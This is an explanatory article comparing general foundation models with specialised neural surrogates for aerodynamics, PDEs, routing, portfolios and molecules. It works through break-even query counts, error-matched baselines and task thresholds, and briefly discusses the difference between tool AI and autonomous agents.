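# When one general model beats many specialised surrogates, and what that implies for AI agents

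## What is compared when one general model replaces many specialised ones?

A surrogate model, or emulator, is a learned model that approximates the output of a slower process, such as a physics simulation, a search through many candidate solutions, or an experiment. Once trained, it returns an answer in milliseconds or seconds. Scientists and engineers use surrogates when they need the same kind of answer many times, such as the drag of many different car bodies.

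Most surrogates serve a narrow purpose. In *Fluid Intelligence*, Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra (2025) observed that most industrially relevant studies in computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of moving air and liquids, had used small datasets, each tailored to one use and one simulation setup. They asked whether the field could have a foundation model, which is a general model pretrained on broad data that people then use directly or adapt to particular tasks. Language, computer vision and weather forecasting already have such models.

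Whether one general model should replace many specialised ones depends partly on cost, and the question arises well beyond physics. AI companies sell general systems for many kinds of work, and some of those systems act with little human direction. Experience with surrogates may help predict demand for such systems, but only if several comparisons are kept separate.

### One engineer, thousands of shapes

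An engineer designing a car or a wing may want to test thousands of shapes. The established tool is a simulator, a program that divides the air around the body into small cells and solves the equations of fluid motion across them. *DrivAerML* (Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues, 2024) simulated 500 variants of one car, using about 160 million cells for each. A typical run took around 40 hours on 1,536 processor cores, and every change of shape needs a new run. At that rate, running a thousand shapes one at a time on the same cores would take about four and a half years.

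A query is a single request for an answer. For a wing, it consists of a shape and flight conditions, such as the speed and the angle at which the wing meets the air. The query space is the range of queries a model is meant to answer, together with how often each kind occurs. Queries also differ in how engineers choose to approximate turbulence, and Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra stress that each choice produces a different system of equations. Two simulators can therefore return different answers for the same car.

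Instead of simulating every candidate, the engineer can train a surrogate for this one family of shapes by running the simulator on a sample of them, training a model on the results and using the model for all remaining queries. The engineer incurs a fixed cost once, before use, and a marginal cost with each further query. The simulator's costs are nearly all marginal, whereas the surrogate's are nearly all fixed. Much of the surrogate's fixed cost is simulation, so it depends heavily on how good a simulator the engineer wants to imitate. The simulations for a public set of 8,000 cars took about three million CPU-hours, or roughly 375 per car, according to *DrivAerNet++* (2024). They used a less computationally demanding method that models the average effect of turbulence. The DrivAerML simulations resolve part of the turbulence and take about 61,000 core-hours per car, so its 500 cars took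 about ten times as much computing time as the other set's 8,000.

*Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026) describes how each new class of vehicle requires repeating the expensive training process. The engineer's only alternative is to start with a model that somebody else has already trained on other shapes. That earlier, broader training is called pretraining. Further training on data from the engineer's own task is called fine-tuning, and using the model on the new task without any such data is called zero-shot use.

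In *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, Raut, Bor and colleagues (2026) pretrained a surrogate on 1,981 simulated SUVs and fine-tuned it on pickup trucks. On all four flow quantities they measured, the model fine-tuned on 100 trucks matched or beat one trained from scratch on 200. The advantage shrank with more trucks. Fine-tuning cut the error in predicted air speed around the truck by 31% with 100 trucks, but cut the errors across the four quantities by only 9–11% with 550.

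In *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design*, Yang, Gholami and colleagues (2026), from the Technical University of Munich and BMW, worked out the resources required by each of the engineer's options for wings. They pretrained a model on nearly 30,000 simulated flows around some 4,200 varied but simplified wings. They then ran about 450 new simulations of detailed variants of one NASA reference wing.

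| Option | Engineer's cost before the first answer | Cost of each further answer | Error in the predicted surface flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the simulator every time | None | About 4 minutes on 160 processors | None (it is the reference) |
| Train a surrogate from scratch | 30.4 hours of simulation, 50 minutes of training | About 30 milliseconds for a wing in nine flight conditions | The baseline for the rows below |
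| Use the pretrained model zero-shot | None | The same 30 milliseconds | About 64% below training from scratch |
| Fine-tune the pretrained model | 30.4 hours of simulation, 50 minutes of training | The same 30 milliseconds | 84% below training from scratch |

The last two rows leave out the simulations of the pretraining wings, which took four months on two computing nodes. Yang and colleagues call this a one-time investment and released the model publicly, so an engineer who downloads it doesn't have to repeat the simulations. A company building its own general model would have to run its own, and would need many wing projects to justify them. Yang and colleagues also note that the 450 task-specific runs took about as much computation as one conventional optimisation of a single wing. An engineer with only one wing to refine may therefore have no use for a surrogate of any kind.

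Adaptation does not always work this well. Nerrise and colleagues took five surrogates pretrained on the DrivAerML cars and fine-tuned each on ten simulations from four other datasets. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in only 17 of 40 comparisons. One likely reason is that the new datasets differed not only in shape but also in simulator or settings, with other turbulence models, scales and flow speeds. In the wing study, a single simulator produced both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data. The pretraining data was also narrower here than in the wing study. A model pretrained on 436 variants of one car is still a specialised model, so its failures on other datasets are only weak evidence against general models.

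### Learning against computing

When the engineer swaps the simulator for a surrogate, a learned model's prediction replaces a fresh computation. This is called amortization, because a large amount of computation is done once, in training, so that each later query needs little. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) explains the idea for optimisation problems, and it applies directly to surrogates. For a query *x*, the slow method gives the answer *F*(*x*) and the model gives *f*(*x*). Training adjusts *f* to make its average error small over the query space, which is represented by a probability distribution *p*(*x*). In one of the tutorial's examples, a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

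Because training averages over *p*(*x*), it does not limit the error on queries that are rare or absent under *p*(*x*), whereas a simulator handles an unusual shape like any other. Amos also remarks that models which replace the whole computation tend to work best when the distribution of problems is not too large. This is a concern for general models, which are meant to cover a large distribution.

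Car makers can choose among simulators, and the faster ones finish within a few hours but are unreliable for complex flows. If a surrogate's errors are as large as those of a faster simulator, its speed should be compared with that simulator's rather than with that of the 40-hour one.

### General against specialised

This comparison is between learned models, and the slow method is used only to supply data and check answers. In *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates*, Zhou, Barati Farimani and colleagues (2026) trained six specialised models, each on one collection of cars or wings, and one general model on all six collections. Every model had the same size and the same number of training steps, so the general model trained for only about a sixth as many steps on each collection as its specialist did.

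Each specialist beat the general model on the dataset it was trained on. For the DrivAerML cars, the specialist's error was 0.048 (as a fraction of the size of the true flow values), against 0.134 for the general model. But the general model did better on the Ahmed body, a simplified car shape that was new to all the models. After fine-tuning on two examples, its error was 0.12, against 0.17 for the best specialist. So the better choice depends on whether the engineer's future queries resemble those for which data are already plentiful.

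Fine-tuning makes the two sides harder to separate, because it often produces another specialised model. When Nerrise and colleagues adapted one surrogate to a new set of cars, its error on the old set rose eightfold. An engineering firm that fine-tunes a general model for every project may therefore still end up with many specialised models, though cheaper ones. The more ambitious aim is a model that needs no adaptation. Wiesner, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, call this "train once, deploy anywhere" and trained a single model on seven datasets, from shock waves to heat flow. The user supplies a few successive snapshots of a physical system, and the model predicts the next ones without being given the equations.

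Wiesner and colleagues' results also show that a general model can be the best learned model available while an engineer would still do better to run the simulator. On single-step prediction across the test data, the next-best multi-physics model had about seven times the error of theirs. But errors accumulate over longer sequences, and Wiesner and colleagues say that no such model is capable of high-fidelity predictions, "let alone replacing numerical solvers".

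### Agent against tool

All the models so far only return predictions. Yang and colleagues put their wing model behind a web page called WebWing, where a designer drags control points to reshape a wing and gets the predicted pressures almost at once. The designer decides what to try next and when the wing is good enough. This is tool AI, a system that gives information or results and leaves the decision and the action to a person. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. In the designer's place, an agent would propose shapes, query the model, run a full simulation where a prediction seemed unreliable, and submit a finished design.

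Both arrangements could use the same wing model, but its errors would not do the same harm in each. According to the wing study, automatic optimisation is highly sensitive to predicted performance, and even modest errors can mislead it. A search for the lowest predicted drag will tend to find shapes whose drag the model underestimates. A designer looking at the pressure map has some chance of noticing the error. Removing the designer can therefore raise the accuracy a buyer needs, even when the model and the task stay the same.

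Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do, and autonomy is how far it acts without human approval. The two vary independently, though people often treat them as a single scale running from simple programs to human-like AI. *Engineering the future*, a Keep The Future Human essay arguing that AI should remain a human tool, makes this distinction and supplies two of the examples below, the auction bot and the small language model.

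| | Gives answers; a person acts | Chooses and carries out actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A surrogate for one family of wings | A bot that bids in auctions |
| **General** | A weather model such as Aurora; a small language model | An assistant that takes a goal in plain language and pursues it with whatever software it needs |

The weather model is general only by the standards of its field, since it can forecast many quantities for many places but cannot draft a letter. It also takes no actions. The bidding bot spends money without asking for approval, but it can do nothing else. Keep The Future Human also considers capability, and gives AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as an example of a highly capable but narrow system. The essay uses "Tool AI" more loosely than the definition above, counting the bidding bot as a tool because people can control it. In other sources, the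 term may refer either to who acts or to who is in control.

### Why emulators are useful evidence

Arguments about general and specialised AI usually lack numbers that both sides accept, but studies of emulators can provide them. Researchers can measure the resources an emulator needs in processor-hours and number of simulations, and can measure its error on shapes outside its training data because the simulator can produce the reference answer for each one. They can also isolate a single cause. Nerrise and colleagues gave the two models in each pair the same architecture, data and stopping rule, and varied only the starting weights and a learning rate suited to each, so the gap in error is a fair estimate of the effect of pretraining.

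Surrogates are scored against simulations, which are themselves approximations. DrivAerML compares its simulations with wind-tunnel measurements and reports generally close agreement, with some deviations, for example in the vertical force on the car. A surrogate trained on those simulations inherits the deviations, and its published error does not include them. This matters little when choosing between a general and a specialised surrogate, since both inherit the same deviations.

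Extending the comparison from emulators to an economy of AI agents requires a further argument. An agent's output is a course of action, which seldom has a reference answer to check it against, and its value to a buyer depends on how much supervision the agent needs and the harm its mistakes cause, as well as on the price of an answer. Even a clear win for general emulators would show only that broad training can make answers cheap, and cheap answers might help people who use tools as much as they help agents.

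## How many queries must a learned model answer to repay its training?

The break-even point is the number of queries at which a surrogate's savings over a conventional method cover its fixed cost.

### The break-even count

Let B be the fixed cost of generating the data and training the model. Let C_inference be the cost of one prediction and C_classical the cost of one answer from a conventional method. After N queries, the surrogate has cost B + N × C_inference in total, and the conventional method has cost N × C_classical. The two totals are equal at

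N* = B / (C_classical − C_inference)

If a prediction takes at least as much compute as a conventional answer, there are no savings to offset B. N* is then infinite, meaning that no number of queries can make up for the training.

In the wing study by Yang and colleagues, B was about 31 hours and each conventional answer took about 4 minutes. If an hour of training counts the same as an hour of simulation, the surrogate breaks even after roughly 460 queries, about 450 of which only offset the time spent simulating the training data. For models whose predictions take almost no time, *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026) gives the general rule that N* is approximately the number of training simulations, plus the training time divided by the time of one simulation. A surrogate must therefore answer more queries than it had training examples before it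 saves anything, as Huang, Wang and colleagues stress in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026). This holds whenever each training example takes at least as long to produce as one conventional answer.

The speedup per query, which papers usually advertise, matters less than one might expect. A surrogate 10 times as fast as the simulator already saves 90% of the computing time per query. One that is 1,000 times as fast saves 99.9%, which lowers N* by only about a tenth if B stays the same. Huang and colleagues cite the original paper on the Fourier neural operator, a widely used network for problems of this kind. In its showcase application, a 440-fold speedup per query shrinks to about 1.5-fold once data generation and training are included. A faster network can still lower N* substantially by reducing the computing time needed for training.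 Huang and colleagues estimate that in one of their own experiments, a network ten times as fast would have cut N* about eightfold.

### Why the baseline must be equally accurate

The count comes from McGreivy and Hakim (2024), who recommended in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* that every paper on learned solvers report it. They defined C_classical as the computing time a conventional method needs to match the model's accuracy. The accuracy must match because engineers can get a rougher answer much sooner by running a simulator on a coarser grid or stopping it after fewer iterations. If they compare a rough surrogate with the precise simulator that produced its training data, they credit the surrogate with time that a coarser simulation would also have saved. McGreivy and Hakim remark that such a comparison could make a method appear orders of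 magnitude faster than itself. They also require that the conventional method be efficient for the problem. A baseline that meets both requirements is called an error-matched baseline, and it is the conventional method that matches the learned model's accuracy in the least computing time.

Most of the literature they reviewed broke at least one of these rules. Of the 76 papers they found that claimed to beat a conventional method on equations related to fluid flow, they judged that 60 used a weak baseline. They redid ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional method won seven. The Fourier neural operator's advantage fell from about 1,000-fold to 7-fold. Another network, DeepONet, went from 24 times faster than its baseline to 10 times slower.

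These results mostly concern simple equations on simple domains. The review left out weather, as well as simulations that average over turbulence or resolve only part of it, which are the usual kind for cars, so its 79% failure rate may not apply to the car and wing surrogates. Some of its judgements are also open to dispute, since six of the 15 replies from the reviewed papers' authors disagreed.

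The choice of baseline can change N* by a large factor even within one study. *Efficient Neural Surrogates for Linear Radiation Transport* (2026) trained a model of how radiation moves through a small cavity. The model broke even after about 781 queries when compared with the high-resolution solver, which took 36 seconds per run, and after about 15,322 when compared with the low-resolution solver, which took under 2 seconds. The higher figure applies if the low-resolution answers would have been good enough.

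A need for high accuracy can also make N* infinite. In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) ignored the computation spent on data and training, the most favourable assumption for a learned model, and compared only the computation needed for each new answer. They tested flow through porous ground, a swirling two-dimensional fluid and air pressure on car surfaces. At low to moderate accuracy, the networks could be much faster than the conventional solvers on all three problems. At high accuracy, the conventional solvers were faster on all three, and larger networks and more training data brought diminishing improvements. An engineer who needs answers that precise would never make up for the computation spent training one of these networks, however many queries they ran.

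One way round this is to keep the conventional solver and use the network only to supply its first guess, as *NOWS* (2025) does. The solver still refines every answer, so the network's errors need not remain in the result, but each query saves only the work that a good first guess removes. The break-even formula is the same, with the time saved per solve as the denominator. The network can also be trained on coarse simulations, which take less compute, and then used to supply first guesses on finer grids, where each solve has more time to save.

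### Eight models on four problems

Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, turned the recommendation into a working procedure. They knew of no earlier study that had used the count. They tested eight models, four of which they trained from scratch: FFNO (a refined Fourier neural operator), EddyFormer, DISCO and DPOT. The other four were pretrained models that they fine-tuned for each problem: three sizes of Poseidon, from 21 million to 629 million parameters, and HalfWalrus, with about 640 million.

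Three of the four main problems are standard test equations on a square whose opposite edges join up. The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluid flow, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation produces chaotic patterns, and the Gray–Scott equations describe chemicals that react as they spread. The fourth, BreakFlow, is new and simulates flow past several rectangular obstacles.

Zhang and colleagues measured all costs in wall-clock time and ran networks and conventional solvers on the same type of graphics processor. They chose time over a count of arithmetic operations because networks and solvers use hardware so differently. In one test, the profiler recorded about 90 times as many operations per second for the network FFNO as for a conventional solver.

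For each training budget, the researchers looked for the split between generating data and training that gave the lowest error. They searched directly at small budgets and extrapolated the best split to larger ones. They then measured the trained model's error, found the fastest setting of the conventional solver that was at least as accurate, and used the formula to calculate N*. The table gives N* at the largest budgets, which were about 18 hours for the first three problems and nearly five days for the obstacle flow. The figures in brackets are the average error relative to the size of the true values.

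| Model | Navier–Stokes | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Gray–Scott | Obstacle flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From scratch** | | | | |
| FFNO | 1.6 million (0.14%) | 7.3 million (0.18%) | 396,000 (3.9%) | 3,068 (11%) |
| EddyFormer | 2.6 million (0.07%) | Infinite (0.18%) | 188,000 (0.6%) | 5,227 (16%) |
| DPOT | 2.7 million (3.3%) | 5.3 million (1.0%) | 2.8 million (20%) | 3,483 (4.1%) |
| DISCO | 45 million (6.1%) | Infinite (29%) | Infinite (59%) | 28,068 (81%) |
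| **Pretrained** | | | | |
| Poseidon, small | 1.5 million (0.01%) | 2.7 million (0.16%) | 136,000 (0.15%) | 3,483 (7.0%) |
| Poseidon, medium | 1.5 million (0.03%) | 2.7 million (0.16%) | 136,000 (0.10%) | 3,483 (5.4%) |
| Poseidon, large | 1.5 million (0.04%) | 2.8 million (0.35%) | 138,000 (0.18%) | 3,484 (5.3%) |
| HalfWalrus | 1.6 million (0.09%) | Infinite (0.75%) | Infinite (21%) | 5,321 (16%) |

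Zhang and colleagues conclude that a learned model generally repays its training after hundreds of thousands of queries on the easy problems and a few thousand on the obstacle flow. The figures vary with the budget. With a budget of only 1,000 seconds, the small Poseidon needed about 28,000 queries on Navier–Stokes and 2,600 on Gray–Scott.

Most of the gap between problems comes from the time a conventional simulation takes, which averaged 0.04 seconds for Navier–Stokes and 137 seconds for the obstacle flow. The small Poseidon used 0.3% of its largest Navier–Stokes budget on data and nearly all the rest on training, which had to be offset by savings of about 0.04 seconds per query. For the obstacle flow, 57% of its budget went to about 1,750 simulations, and N* was about twice the number of simulations.

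More training can push the break-even point further away. When the small Poseidon's Navier–Stokes training budget rose from 4,000 to 64,000 seconds, its error fell from 0.14% to 0.01%, but N* rose sixteenfold, from 93,000 to 1.5 million. These figures imply that at 4,000 seconds the model already saved almost all the computing time of a full simulation. Further training could therefore hardly increase the saving, and would be worthwhile only if the task required the extra accuracy.

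A model with low error can also fail to save enough time to offset its training, however many queries it answers. On Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, EddyFormer was as accurate as FFNO, but its predictions took longer than an equally accurate conventional simulation. Zhang and colleagues also highlight FFNO, which had the lowest N* on the obstacle flow despite a higher error than DPOT and the Poseidon models. That ranking deserves little weight, because the published figures imply that FFNO saved 137 seconds per query and the Poseidon models about 121, yet the solver matched to a less accurate model should take no longer than the one matched to a more accurate model.

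### Pretrained models against models trained from scratch

Pretraining helped most when the budget for the new task was small. On Gray–Scott with a budget of 1,000 seconds, the small Poseidon needed about 2,600 queries to break even, while the best model trained from scratch needed about 28,000. With 64,000 seconds, they needed 136,000 and 188,000. On Navier–Stokes, the best pretrained model needed slightly fewer queries than the best model trained from scratch, and on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky it needed about half as many.

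Pretraining did not help on the obstacle flow, where surrogates broke even after the fewest queries. DPOT, trained from scratch, had the same N* as the Poseidon models and a lower average error. Size did not reliably help either. With equal training compute, the large Poseidon was the weakest of its family on every problem except the obstacle flow, although it had ranked far ahead of the smaller versions in earlier tests of accuracy.

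As in the wing study, these figures leave out pretraining, which Zhang and colleagues treat as an overhead shared across many tasks. They also leave out the trial runs used to choose training settings.

### Harder problems

Zhang and colleagues also made individual problems harder in three ways while keeping the budget fixed. The results for FFNO at the largest budgets were:

- On Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, N* was infinite in one dimension, 7.3 million in two and 94,000 in three. The error rose slightly, from 0.17% to 0.20%.
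- On Gray–Scott, lengthening the simulation from 25 to 200 frames cut N* from 2.5 million to 396,000, while the error rose from 0.3% to 3.9%.
- On the obstacle flow, moving from slow, steady flow to flow that sheds regular vortices cut N* from 8,783 to 2,510, while the error rose from 0.4% to 28%.

The large Poseidon model followed the same pattern. In each case, the computation needed by the error-matched conventional solver grew much faster than the computation needed for a prediction. This is encouraging for surrogates because engineers most want to speed up the problems that require the most computation.

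A low N* does not mean that a model's answers are accurate enough to use. When FFNO's error is 28%, its baseline is a conventional simulation that may be just as far off, and an engineer who needs better accuracy can use neither. Zhang and colleagues say that N* should be read together with the error. They also computed a version of N* that matches the two methods by their error on the worst test case instead of their average error. For the small Poseidon on the obstacle flow, this raised N* from about 3,500 to 28,000, because the model's worst error was 51%, which a very coarse simulation could match with little compute.

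A problem must also become harder for the conventional method the surrogate would replace, and a finer grid alone does not guarantee this. Huang and colleagues trained Fourier neural operators on 1,000 examples of flow through porous ground. N* rose from about 30,000 on a 64 × 64 grid to about 900,000 on a 512 × 512 grid. The network's error depended on its training data, so the finer grid did not reduce it. A conventional solution on a coarse grid could still match the network's accuracy, while the network had become slower.

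### Delivery routes, portfolios and molecules

The same arithmetic applies outside physics. *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers* (Afifi, 2026) measured energy use. The task was to route delivery vehicles of limited capacity to 50 customers. The conventional method was hybrid genetic search, which repeatedly recombines and improves candidate routes. It can stop at any time, and longer runs give better routes.

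Training one network took 4.62 megajoules. The network then used about 6.60 joules per problem, while a ten-second run of the genetic search used 40.69 joules, so the network saved 34.09 joules each time. At that rate, it must solve about 135,000 problems to save as much energy as its training used.

Both methods passed Afifi's quality test, which required routes within 5% of the best known cost. But so did a genetic search of ten iterations, which used 0.184 joules per problem. Its routes were on average 2.0% longer than the best known ones, compared with 1.8% for the network. The network uses about 36 times as much energy per problem as this short search, so no number of problems would recover the energy used to train it. None of the networks that passed the test used less energy than the short search. A firm that already runs the ten-second search could save energy by switching to the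 network, but it would save far more by shortening the search.

A firm may also need to retrain its model, for example when its customers or delivery areas change. Afifi shows that if the firm retrains after every R problems, each cycle saves energy only when the training energy divided by R is less than the energy saved per problem. Retraining every 100,000 problems would add 46.2 joules to each one, more than the 34.09 joules saved. To save energy, each trained model must therefore answer more than N* queries before it is replaced, however many queries the firm expects in total.

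N* can reach the billions when a conventional answer takes very little computation. In *Learning the Efficient Frontier*, Chatigny, Sergienko and colleagues (2023) trained a network to choose the mix of investments with the highest return at a given level of risk. They estimated that training emitted 5.71 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent. A billion answers emit 1.39 kg with the conventional optimiser and 0.03 kg with the network, so the network needs about 4.2 billion evaluations to offset its training. Including the 1.39 kg emitted to produce the billion solved examples it learned from raises the count to about 5.2 billion. Chatigny and colleagues say a single financial organisation would still pass 4.2 billion in less than a week, because it runs the calculation across huge numbers of simulated markets.

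Molecular design is at the other extreme, because each query replaces an entire search. *Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (bin Javaid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes AMORTIX, a model trained to add atoms to a given molecular core so that the result might work as a drug. Training used about 50,000 calls to oracles, the programs that score candidate molecules, after which the model needed none for a new core. On a task that combined two biological targets with drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, two conventional search methods needed about 500 and 330 calls per core, so AMORTIX broke even after roughly 100 and 150 cores respectively. On tasks with a single target, the searches needed more calls, so AMORTIX broke even after 7 to 65 cores.

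Here the learned model also produced better results, scoring 0.62 on the combined task against 0.46 and 0.48 for the searches, so comparing the methods at equal quality would not have helped the searches. But each new design objective required a new training run. The count also includes only oracle calls, and the oracles in this study were fast stand-ins for the slow simulations that would make saving calls valuable. Training took four to five hours, about as long as one of the searches took on 10 to 15 cores.

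### What else moves N*

Hardware can change N* as much as the choice of model. On a second machine, Afifi's threshold against the ten-second search was about 23,000 problems instead of 135,000, partly because the energy figure for the genetic search on that machine included an idle graphics processor. The portfolio network's speedup also depends on hardware. Chatigny and colleagues report a speedup of up to 615-fold, but this compares a graphics processor with a single processor thread. When they ran the conventional optimiser on the same graphics processor, the network was only about three times as fast, and about 1.2 times as fast when both used the same numerical precision.

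Batch size affects N* because a graphics processor is most efficient when it handles many queries at once. Zhang and colleagues timed each network on the largest batch that fitted in memory and divided the time by the number of queries. A company screening thousands of independent designs can batch its queries this way. In a search where each new design depends on the last result, queries may have to run one at a time, so each prediction takes longer and N* rises. Conventional methods can benefit from batches too. The portfolio optimiser reached its top speed on a graphics processor only with batches of 1.2 million problems, compared with 80,000 for the network.

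The error tolerance determines which methods qualify for the comparison. When Afifi raised it from 5% to 10% for routes with 100 customers, a faster way of running one of the networks qualified. It used less energy per problem than any genetic search that qualified, so N* became finite, at about 103 million problems.

Total computation matters less in applications that need an answer within a fixed time, such as a walking robot that must choose its next movement before it falls. Amos notes that researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, almost always train a network to choose the action instead of solving an optimisation problem at each step. If the conventional method cannot finish in time, a surrogate may be worth training even when it will answer far fewer than N* queries. The surrogate should still be compared with a conventional method of matching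 error, because a rougher conventional method may also be fast enough.

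## When does one general model cost less than many specialised ones?

A company with many prediction tasks can train a specialised model for each, or train one general model and adapt it to all of them. Training the general model usually takes far more computation than training any one specialised model. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how many tasks there are, how many queries each one gets and how much the tasks have in common.

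### The task threshold

Suppose the company has K tasks with V queries each. Training a specialist costs F_s, and each of its answers costs c_s. Training the general model costs F_g, adapting it to one task costs a, and each of its answers costs c_g. The two totals are:

Specialists: K × (F_s + V × c_s)

General model: F_g + K × (a + V × c_g)

They are equal when the number of tasks is

K* = F_g / [F_s − a − V × (c_g − c_s)]

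The bracket is the general model's saving on each task, which is the cost of training a specialist minus the cost of adaptation and any extra cost of running the general model. The formula works like the one for N*, with tasks in place of queries. When K is above K*, the general model has economies of scope, meaning that producing several things together costs less than producing each separately. Economies of scale instead make each unit cheaper as a firm produces more of the same thing, as when a specialist's training cost is spread over more queries.

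A general model is often larger than a specialist and so costs more to run. In that case the saving per task shrinks as V grows, and it disappears at

V* = (F_s − a) / (c_g − c_s)

Above V* queries per task, specialists are cheaper however many tasks there are.

In an invented example measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor used for one hour), F_g is 10,000, F_s is 100, a is 10, c_g is 0.01 and c_s is 0.001. These values make V* 10,000 queries per task. At 1,000 queries per task, the general model saves 81 GPU-hours on each task, so it uses fewer GPU-hours overall once there are at least 124 tasks. For 200 tasks, the specialists would use 20,200 GPU-hours and the general model 14,000.

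| Queries per task | GPU-hours saved per task | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89.1 | 113 |
| 1,000 | 81 | 124 |
| 5,000 | 45 | 223 |
| 9,000 | 9 | 1,112 |
| 10,000 or more | None | No number is enough |

The threshold is sensitive to the cost of a specialist. If F_s fell from 100 to 30, perhaps because AI agents made specialists easier to build, K* at 1,000 queries would rise from 124 to 910 and V* would fall to about 2,200.

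The gap in running costs also varies. In *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?* (2024), a small language model ran about four times as fast as a large one, while the calculation here assumes a tenfold gap. With a fourfold gap, V* would be 30,000. A small specialist can also outperform a larger general model in its domain, according to *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered-Importance Sampling* (2024).

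Sometimes the general model is the smaller one. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025) compared models for diagnosing eye disease from images. RETFound, a specialised model pretrained on retinal images, has 303 million parameters but was the most accurate on only one of four tasks, grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy. On the other three, general models with under 30 million parameters, pretrained on everyday photographs, were good enough. These smaller models would probably also cost less to run. If so, V* would not exist, because more queries would only add to the general model's advantage.

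### Comparing at equal accuracy

The formula assumes that both options are equally accurate, so F_s has to be the cost of a specialist that matches the adapted general model. In the wing study by Yang and colleagues, fine-tuning cost as much as training from scratch but produced a far more accurate model. A specialist would probably have needed many more simulations to match it, so F_s was probably higher than a. Taking the two training costs at face value would set a equal to F_s, and the general model would appear to save nothing.

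The pickup-truck study by Raut and colleagues allows a rough estimate of K*, counting only simulations. Pretraining on 1,981 SUV simulations saved at least 100 truck simulations. If other types of vehicle behave like pickups, pretraining will have saved as many simulations as it used after at most about 20 types. A car maker that needed the SUV model anyway would save simulations from the first additional type.

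### Uneven demand

Real tasks rarely get equal numbers of queries. Once a general model exists, the cheapest plan is to use it for every task with fewer than V* queries and train specialists for the rest. Building the general model is worthwhile if it saves more than F_g in total on the low-volume tasks.

Suppose the costs are the same as in the example, and the company has 290 rare tasks with 100 queries each and 10 frequent tasks with 100,000 queries each.

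| Plan | Training and adaptation | Running | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 specialists | 30,000 | 1,029 | 31,029 |
| General model for everything | 13,000 | 10,290 | 23,290 |
| General model for the rare tasks, 10 specialists for the frequent ones | 13,900 | 1,290 | 15,190 |

In the cheapest plan, the general model serves 97% of the tasks but answers only 3% of the queries. Whether general models appear to beat specialised ones therefore depends on whether one counts tasks or queries.

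A general model can also make it practical to use a learned model for tasks that would otherwise never have had one. A task with too few queries to justify training a specialised model may still have enough to justify adapting a general one.

### What the tasks share

The saving in training, F_s − a, comes from what the tasks have in common. Baxter (1995), in *Learning Internal Representations*, worked out how much data this can save. He divided a learner into a shared part, which turns raw input into useful features, and a small separate part for each task. Let s be the number of examples needed to learn the shared part and p the number needed to learn each separate part. Ignoring constant factors, a learner needs p + s examples per task if it learns each task on its own, but only p + s/n if it learns n tasks together.

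For example, if s is 10,000 and p is 100, a task learned alone needs 10,100 examples, while 100 tasks learned together need 200 each. A new task then needs only about 100, provided the shared part was learned from enough tasks. Baxter argued that s is much larger than p in areas such as speech and character recognition. In a small experiment with 14 functions that recognise patterns in a row of ten pixels, the number of examples needed per task fell as the number of tasks rose.

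Baxter's guarantee for new tasks requires a very large number of training tasks because it covers the worst case. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) showed in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* that a few tasks with plenty of data each can be enough if the tasks are diverse, meaning that together they depend on all the features a new task might use. For example, a model trained on a thousand nearly identical cars learns little about features that matter only for wings.

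On this theory, learning n tasks together takes s + np examples, while learning them separately takes n(s + p), so sharing saves data from the second task onward. The general model in the example needs 124 tasks because it costs 100 times as much to train as a specialist. A ratio that high is plausible for a model with very broad training data, since any one task uses only part of what the model has learned.

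Experiments with physics models support the idea that diverse pretraining matters. In *Tadpole*, Liu, Koehler and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on three-dimensional simulations of seven systems of equations. Versions pretrained on only one or three of the systems were worse at compressing and reconstructing unfamiliar flows. The team then adapted the model to predict turbulent flow near a surface. Its predictions over ten steps had 49% less error than those of the same network trained from scratch, although adaptation adjusted 77.7% fewer parameters. That suggests a low *a*, but computing time may not have fallen as much, because every training step still runs the whole network.

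### When tasks interfere

Training on one task can also make a model worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. In preliminary tests for *Mixture-of-Experts Operator Transformer for Large-Scale PDE Pre-Training* (2025), training one network on several versions of the same fluid equations raised the average error by 80% compared with training on each dataset alone. Mixing three unrelated types of equation raised it by up to 5,000%. *Eradicating Negative Transfer in Multi-Physics Foundation Models via Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) attributes such failures to sharp differences between physical processes, for example in how abruptly they change. If all the processes share all of a network's parameters, training on one can overwrite what the network learned about another.

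Even similar tasks must share a model's fixed capacity and training. Zhou and colleagues, who compared specialised and general models of cars and wings, also trained models of the same size on different numbers of datasets. On the DrivAerNet cars, error rose from 0.143 for the specialist to 0.151 for a model trained on two datasets, 0.164 for four and 0.174 for six. Each extra dataset left fewer training steps for these cars as well as less capacity.

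Fine-tuning does not always make a pretrained model as accurate as one trained from scratch. *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models* (2026) tested a model pretrained on equations related to the target. With 16 simulations of the new system, its error was 0.186, against 0.094 for a model trained from scratch. Tripling the amount of fine-tuning did not change the error. With only one simulation, the two models were about equal. *PI-JEPA* (2026) found a similar problem in a model of chemicals that spread and react. With 500 labelled examples, the pretrained model's error was 0.065, against 0.024 for training from scratch. In cases like these, the general model may never match the specialist's accuracy, however much it is adapted, which would make K* infinite.

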